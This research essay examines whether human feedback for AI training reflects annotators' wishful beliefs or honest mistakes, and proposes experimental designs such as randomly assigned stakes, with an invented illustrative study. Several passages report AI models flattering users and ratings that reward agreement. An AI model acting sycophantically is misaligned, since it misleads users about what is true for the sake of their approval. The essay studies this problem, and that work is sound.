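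This is evidence that user ratings can reward agreement in practice, although OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It isn't evidence of why users liked the answers, because a user who wanted an answer to be true, one who believed it and one who couldn't check it would all click the same thumbs-up button. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users who rate an answer straight after reading it usually haven't had time to find out whether it was right.

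Conversations can also give users an honest but mistaken belief before they give a rating. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a rule about numbers. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted people's own guesses. Someone who takes such examples for a fair sample will become more confident in a wrong guess, even if they apply Bayes' theorem correctly and don't care what the number rule is.

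### Rating assistants that agree or disagree

Experiments can vary how agreeable an assistant is. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two to be more or less flattering, and one had no special instructions. Participants stated their opinion and their confidence before and after each discussion.

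On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect and the most flattering version 4.47. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the version without special instructions (3.73 compared with 4.26). Their confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 3.6% of discussions with the version without special instructions.

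People may have disliked having their opinions challenged. But the instructions also changed the assistant's tone, and Naveed and Fain accept that they can't separate the effect of the tone from the effect of the challenge. The questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, also had no agreed answer, and somebody who honestly thought the assistant was wrong had good reason to trust it less.

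More agreement didn't always lead to higher ratings. Neither flattering version scored significantly better than the version without instructions, perhaps because that one was already quite agreeable. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced people's opinions and 4.56 for one that opposed them. If people mainly wanted to hear their own opinion, they should have trusted the reinforcing chatbot most. Two participants also noticed that the opposing chatbot sometimes changed its position, which is an honest reason to distrust it.

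A wish to be right is a more plausible motive when people ask about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who discussed personal conflicts rated themselves 13% more likely to use a flattering model again than a less flattering one. They may have enjoyed hearing that they had behaved well, but they may also have honestly believed it and thought the model that agreed with them was more perceptive.

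### Annotators' attitudes and the problem of priors

Researchers need information about annotators to connect their judgments with motives. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) recorded the attitudes of 641 Americans who rated 15 social media posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and the association was weaker but in the same direction.

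Some of these annotators may have wanted to believe that such posts were harmless. But the scale measures beliefs, including the belief that racial inequality doesn't exist, and someone who holds that belief will honestly see less racism in a post. The researchers also asked annotators for their own opinions, so their ratings could differ without anyone being wrong about the facts.

The same problem arises when a question has a correct answer. Suppose an AI tells annotators either that a policy reduced crime or that it failed to, and they judge how likely the answer is to be right. They know that the AI gets such questions right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. Supporters of the policy start out 70% sure that it worked, and opponents start out 70% sure that it failed. None of the annotators wants either answer to be true, and they all follow Bayes' rule.

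| | AI's answer is "it worked" | AI's answer is "it failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 78% | 39% |
| Opponent | 39% | 78% |

A supporter who reads that the policy worked multiplies odds of 70 to 30 by 60/40 and reaches a probability of 78%. For the opposite answer, the supporter starts from odds of 30 to 70 and reaches only 39%. Each side therefore rates its own answer 39 points higher.

Now suppose everybody starts at 50%, but a wish multiplies the odds of a welcome answer by 7/3 and divides the odds of an unwelcome one by the same amount. This produces the same four percentages, so more ratings of this kind could not show which explanation was right. Asking annotators for their beliefs before they see the answer would separate the two cases, but it would not detect a wish that had already affected the starting belief.

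Most human feedback data can't show whether people on opposite sides of an issue judge the same answers differently. For example, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing How Annotators Think* that HH-RLHF has only one annotator for each pair of answers.

### Reading traces and response times

De Langis and colleagues recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, with three people judging each pair. The text stayed blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it. Readers went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases and to the rejected one in 25.4%, and they skipped more words in the rejected answer.

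People who avoid unwelcome arguments would read this way, but so would people who quickly notice that an answer is bad. Many of the requests were also about subjects where hardly anyone has a motive, such as seasoning for beef patties. A more useful test would compare how much annotators skip when an answer supports their own view with how much they skip when an equally good answer opposes it.

Even then, equal attention wouldn't rule out a motive. In Thaler's experiment, partisans spent almost the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages but trusted the welcome ones more. Slow reading is ambiguous too. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators who disagreed with each other had read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word) than those who agreed (315). They interpret slow reading as a sign of uncertainty, which could come as easily from a difficult comparison as from reluctance to accept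 an answer.

### Repeat labels, confidence and stated reasons

Showing annotators the same pair twice can reveal carelessness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose judging annotators by whether they make the same choice both times, because experts who disagree with each other may have different preferences. In their model, an annotator either considers a pair carefully or chooses at random.

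Suppose a rater considers pairs carefully 80% of the time, always makes the same choice when she does, and flips a coin otherwise. She will contradict herself on about 18% of repeated pairs. A partisan who always picks the answer that favours her party will never contradict herself, and neither will someone with a stable but mistaken belief. Repeat labels can therefore help exclude random errors, but they can't separate motivated beliefs from consistent honest mistakes.

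Stated confidence can help identify people who couldn't check a claim, since someone who is guessing should report low confidence. But it can't separate motivated beliefs from honest mistakes, because people can be equally sure of either.

Annotators' own explanations are also unreliable, because people may not mention agreement unless they are asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated chatbots for uncritical agreement gave much higher scores to the ones designed to be flattering. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), five of 24 people noticed slight differences between a flattering chatbot and a less flattering one, but attributed them to qualities such as depth, formatting or tone. An annotator who says she preferred an answer because it was clearer may be right, or she may not have noticed that it agreed with her.

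## Adapting the experiments to the collection of AI training data

Developers who are still collecting feedback can randomly assign which answer each annotator has a reason to hope for. This lets them learn more about motives than they could from existing data.

### Why more labels are not enough

Reward models usually assume that an annotator's choice depends only on how good the two answers are. A simple way to allow for motives is to add a second term:

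log odds of choosing A over B = (quality of A − quality of B) + m × wish

Here "quality" means how good an answer seems to people with no stake in it, so it includes any honest mistakes they share. An annotator's wish is +1 if they want A to be right, −1 if they want B to be right, and 0 if they don't care. The number m measures how strongly wishes affect labels.

Suppose A is the more flattering answer and every annotator wants it to be right. If A is better by 0.2 and m, the effect of that wish, is 0.3, the log odds of choosing A are 0.5 and annotators choose it 62% of the time. If A is better by 0.5 and m is zero, they also choose it 62% of the time. Their choices depend only on the sum of the two numbers, so we could not tell these two cases apart even with a million labels.

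Now suppose a coin toss decides which answer each annotator hopes for. If the quality difference is 0.2 and m is 0.3, the log odds of choosing A are 0.5 for annotators who want A and −0.1 for those who want B, so the two groups choose A 62% and 48% of the time. The average of the two log odds is the quality difference, and half the gap between them is m.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a general version of this result. In its model, each annotator has a personal bias towards answers with some attribute, such as length. Researchers can work out from the votes how much more biased one annotator is than another, but not how biased annotators are on average. This is because the predicted votes stay the same if you add the same amount to every annotator's bias and subtract it from the quality of every answer with the attribute.

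*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about users who learn by trying options repeatedly. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but a user mistakes half of its failures for successes. That user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices can't tell them apart. The researchers show that an observer can expose confirmation bias by making a favoured option fail several times in a row, because an unbiased user gives up on it and a biased one doesn't. But the test can fail when the distortion doesn't depend on what the user already believes. It also doesn't establish motive, since someone can have confirmation bias without wanting anything in particular.

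Averaging over more annotators doesn't help if they share a wish. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes this point about stress, which can push many annotators' labels in the same direction. Measuring how careful each annotator is doesn't help either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that give each annotator a number for how closely their choices follow quality. That number captures carelessness, which pulls choices towards 50:50, but not a wish that pulls them to one side.

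### Six possible designs

The table ranks six designs from 1 (best) to 6, by how easily a developer could use them and by how well they would separate motivated beliefs from honest mistakes. The rankings are rough judgments.

| Design | Ease | Strength | Tried on annotators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random stakes in which answer is right | 3 | 1 | Proposal |
| Judging the source of an uninformative message | 6 | 2 | Proposal |
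| Judging one's own work or a stranger's | 5 | 3 | Proposal, with some related trials |
| A reference answer that annotators may decline to open | 2 | 4 | Crowdworkers have reviewed evidence, but using refusals as a test is a proposal |
| Delayed questions about past corrections | 4 | 5 | Proposal |
| Bonuses for labels that someone later checks | 1 | 6 | Yes, including in 2025, but to improve accuracy |

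### Random stakes

A developer could show annotators two answers that disagree about a fact, and give each annotator a ticket for one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The ticket pays 50 cents if that answer is right. Annotators then label which answer is right, and earn a bonus for accurate labels. The instructions must make clear that the label has no effect on the ticket, since people might otherwise choose the answer on their ticket to get paid. To prevent hedging, the developer should pay out only the ticket or the bonus, picked at random.

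This is the experiment with farmers and bakers, but using answers instead of wheat prices. Both groups read the same text, so ignorance and confusing writing affect them equally. The developer should also choose the requests. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that feedback often comes from users who judge answers to their own queries, which makes it hard to separate what users are trying to achieve from what they ask about.

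The design needs questions with known answers and a modest budget for tickets. Its main weakness is that the developer creates the motive. A gap between the groups would show that 50 cents can bias labels, but not that annotators' ordinary wishes bias them. Somebody who hopes a symptom is harmless may be far more biased than somebody who hopes for 50 cents. Annotators should also state how confident they are, to help separate biased beliefs from hopeful guesses.

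### Bonuses for checked labels

Bonuses are the easiest design to introduce because many projects already use them. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews 97 studies of people making decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described their payments, 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus, and the other 41 mentioned only base pay. *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016) randomly varied how a bonus was described. Workers who labelled the emotions in tweets for $0.50 read one of several explanations of how to earn another $0.10.

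In the largest recent trial, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They told half of them that the most accurate 10% would earn an extra £0.75. The bonus had no consistent effect on accuracy. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach, but many participants probably didn't know enough to do better. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

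*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers check labels by hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. These questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the task. In a trial with 90 annotators, mistakes on such questions predicted poor work elsewhere better than mistakes on obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option.

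Annotators who know there is a pass mark may work just hard enough to reach it. In the model in *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues), pay that rises in proportion to measured quality works better than a single pass mark when the developer can check many labels. Checking four times as many labels cuts the loss from imperfect monitoring to about a quarter with proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a pass mark.

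Bonuses for accuracy are a weak test for motives because the errors that remain may still be honest mistakes, as with partisans' answers to surveys. Wishes also have the least influence on questions with very clear answers, so a bonus based on those questions mostly rewards attention. It is better to combine bonuses with randomly assigned stakes and test whether a larger bonus shrinks the gap between the answers of annotators with different stakes.

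A developer who also pays annotators for stating their confidence shouldn't ask how likely they are to exceed a certain score, since Pęski and Stewart's result about tests applies here too. Asking how much they expect to earn from their labels doesn't give them a reason to label badly.

### Judging a source

To adapt Thaler's experiment, a developer could replace the two news sources with two AI models, one always right and the other always wrong. One of the models would tell annotators that, say, a country's murder rate was above or below their own estimate, and the annotators would judge which model it was.

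Greater trust in messages that people want to believe would be strong evidence of a motive, but the task is unlike most annotation, which involves comparing two pieces of text. Few requests have a numerical answer, and each question takes three steps. Researchers would still have to know which answer people want, and they can't assume that party membership reveals it. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found no evidence that crowdworkers favoured their own side when judging whether political statements were true.

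A variant could use annotators' pride instead of their politics. An annotator labels an answer, sees a verdict on her label from either an expert or a coin toss, and estimates how likely it is that the verdict came from the expert. An honest annotator who is fairly sure of her label should doubt a negative verdict more than a positive one, so the developer also needs a control group. Following Kozakiewicz's method, other annotators can make the same judgment about verdicts they only imagine receiving. If annotators dismiss real criticism more readily than imagined criticism, confidence in their labels can't be the whole reason.

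### Optional reference answers

A developer could let annotators open a verified answer, with sources, before they submit a label. Annotators who avoid unwelcome facts would probably open it less often when it might contradict an answer they hope is right. Assigning tickets at random would again show whether hope causes this avoidance.

Annotators who earn a fixed fee per comparison have a simpler reason to skip the reference, which is that reading takes time. The developer could remove this reason by making everyone wait 30 seconds before the next comparison, whether or not they open the reference. Even then, annotators who are sure of the answer have little reason to look. A fair test would therefore compare equally confident annotators who hold different tickets.

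The design may improve the labels even if researchers learn nothing from it about motives. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) found that evidence also reduced partisan bias. That reduction doesn't show whether the original bias was motivated, because evidence both corrects ignorance and makes it harder for people to believe what they want to.

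Looking things up must not take more work for one label than for another. In the trial by Beck and colleagues, some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong than participants who only had to click "incorrect". A researcher who overlooked the extra work might have concluded that the first group wanted to agree with the AI.

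### Delayed questions about corrections

In many projects, reviewers correct annotators' labels. A month after a review, the developer could pay annotators to recall how many of their labels the reviewer overturned. This costs little because the records already exist.

As in Zimmermann's experiment, luck should partly determine how much bad news people get, so the developer could show each annotator a random sample of ten of their own reviewed labels. Other annotators would see the same corrections as feedback on a stranger's work and try to recall them.

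The comparison with a stranger's work is essential because people remember very little about their own labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers. After four of each person's 20 comparisons, Wu immediately showed them the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to object 91% of the time. If people can't recognise a choice they made a moment ago, misremembering it a month later is weak evidence of wishful forgetting.

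Annotators may also have left by then. Beck and colleagues invited 3,187 people back after one week, and only 39% completed the second task. If the annotators with the most corrections are the most likely to leave, results from those who remain will be misleading. Also, annotators who remember their past corrections too favorably don't necessarily produce biased new labels.

### Judging one's own work

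Some projects ask annotators to improve the answer they prefer, as Meta did for its Llama 3 model. If annotators later judge these improved answers, they may rate their own work too generously. To test this, researchers could show annotators the same answer and describe it either as their own or as a stranger's.

Authorship labels affect how readers judge a text. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed 556 people literary passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and by GPT-4, with true, false or no labels. The labels produced a bias of 13.7 percentage points in favour of passages labelled as human. This bias need not be motivated, because a reader may honestly think that people write better than machines.

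False labels might also fail to make people care about the answers. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), people said they felt ownership of work done with AI when they had led the process and made the decisions. Someone who only reads "this is your answer" has done neither. Wu's participants accepted the wrong answers as their own choices, but they may not have felt proud of them.

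An annotator who writes their own answer, such as that a bridge opened in 1932, presumably believes it and will honestly mark it as correct. The experimenter therefore needs people to feel responsible for answers whose key facts they didn't choose.

### An illustrative study

In a hypothetical study, researchers recruit annotators, pair them at random, and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair is the director and which is the watcher. The director tells an AI assistant how to answer 20 factual questions, choosing the structure, examples and tone. The watcher sees the same drafts for the same length of time but has no control over them.

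The researchers supply one key claim for each answer, such as the year a bridge opened. They choose questions that few people can answer, and the computer randomly decides whether each claim is true or false. Everybody knows about half the claims are false. Afterwards, the director and the watcher separately mark each claim as correct or incorrect, without looking it up, and earn a bonus for each accurate label.

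Chance has decided whose work each person is judging, and both members of a pair judge identical answers. If directors mark more claims as correct than watchers do, they may be protecting their own work. But directing an answer could also make people read it more closely. The false claims help to separate these explanations, as these invented results show:

| | Watchers | Directors who only read more closely | Directors who favour their own work |
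|---|---|---|---|
| True claims marked correct | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| False claims marked correct | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| All claims marked correct | 50% | 50% | 55% |

Closer reading helps directors accept true claims and reject false ones, so the share of claims they accept stays at 50%. Wanting the claims to be true makes them accept more of both kinds.

The number of labels the study needs depends on the size of the difference it should detect. For a difference d between two shares near 50%, the usual formula for each group is

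labels = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a difference of five percentage points (d = 0.05), the formula gives about 1,570 labels per group.

That figure assumes that all the labels are independent. In practice, some annotators mark most claims as correct and others mark most as incorrect, so 20 labels from one person carry less information than 20 labels from different people. If two labels by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the researchers must multiply the number by

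1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

This brings each group to about 4,550 labels, or 228 annotators. If the session takes 90 minutes and pays £12 an hour, basic pay for all 456 people is about £8,200.

The number of annotators needed depends heavily on the correlation. Beck and colleagues planned their study of ten tables per person with a multiplier of 1.25, which implies a correlation of about 0.03 under the same formula. With a correlation that low, about 120 annotators per group would be enough.

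Researchers could also save money by having everyone direct ten answers and watch ten. Each person's general leniency would then cancel out, and about 142 people in total would be enough if everyone favoured their own work equally. But people who do both are more likely to guess what the study is about.

The researchers could analyse the labels using a model with a separate term for each annotator and each answer. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used such a model in a study where seven annotators compared the same 60 pairs of stories.

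The study could easily miss a real bias, because directors may take pride in an answer's structure but feel no responsibility for a date that someone else supplied. After the labelling, both groups should complete a short questionnaire about ownership. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) used four questions, on personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. If directors score no higher than watchers, finding no bias would only mean that the experiment had failed to create a motive.

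### What a positive result would justify

Suppose directors mark 55% of claims as correct and watchers mark 50%. The difference in log odds is log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2, which is the motive term for judging one's own work.

The simplest response would be to have people judge only answers they had no part in. If the data already exist, the developer could give less weight to labels on annotators' own work, which would reduce the bias but not remove it. Or the developer could add a term of 0.2 for such labels when training the reward model, to keep the bias out of the model's estimates of quality.

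Corrections like this can work when the developer knows what to correct. Ferrara and colleagues created a dataset in which simulated annotators favoured answers signed with certain names. Their method removed 81% to 95% of the resulting shift in the trained model. In a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 real annotators, it removed about half of the increase in the model's answer length. But the researchers couldn't determine from the judgments how common the names or the long answers should be, so they had to choose a level. An experiment that assigns motives at random could supply part of the missing information, because it directly measures the average effect of a wish.

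The estimate holds only for motives like the one in the experiment, so a correction of 0.2 for pride in one's own work does not apply to political loyalty or fear of illness.

The correction would not reveal anyone's true values either. The remaining labels would still reflect ignorance, a preference for certain tones, and any wish that directors and watchers share. They are also judgments about facts. Two parents may both care most about their child's health, even if one too readily accepts that a vaccine is safe and the other too readily accepts that it is dangerous.

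### Limits

Developers collect many judgments that can't be checked against a known answer, such as which of two replies to a grieving user is kinder. Researchers can't plant errors in such replies, but they could still give each annotator a ticket for one of the replies and let a panel decide which ticket pays. A difference between the two groups' labels would show that the stake had an effect, but not which group was closer to the right answer.

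Annotators may guess the purpose of a study and change their behaviour. A director who realises the researchers are looking for favouritism may become too harsh on her own work. Researchers can ask people afterwards what they thought the study was about, since those who noticed may not have complained. In Wu's experiment, nine participants later described the swapped answers although they had never objected during the task.

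An experiment with stakes also produces biased labels by design. If a coin toss decides the stakes, the biases should roughly cancel out, but only if the developer keeps both groups' labels. It is safest to leave all the experiment's labels out of the training data, because the usual checks might not reveal the damage. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

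An average difference is weak evidence about any one annotator, so a developer can't use the illustrative study to decide which annotators to dismiss. With 20 labels each, chance alone commonly moves a person's share of "correct" labels by about 11 points in either direction, which would hide a bias of five points. Measuring a bias of that size in one person would take about 1,570 labels on their own work and as many on other people's. That is roughly three weeks of labelling at 1,000 labels a week, the rate that Liu, Wang and colleagues use as an example.

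Finally, annotators have to be free to refuse. Wu's participants agreed to take part, were told about the deception in full afterwards and could withdraw their data. They had volunteered through a recruitment website for a single study. An annotator who depends on a company for regular work may not feel able to refuse an experiment that the company runs. The developer should ask for consent separately from the employment contract, guarantee the same pay to those who decline, and keep individual results from the managers who assign work. It could honestly tell people that the study concerns how circumstances affect judgments, without revealing which difference the researchers expect.
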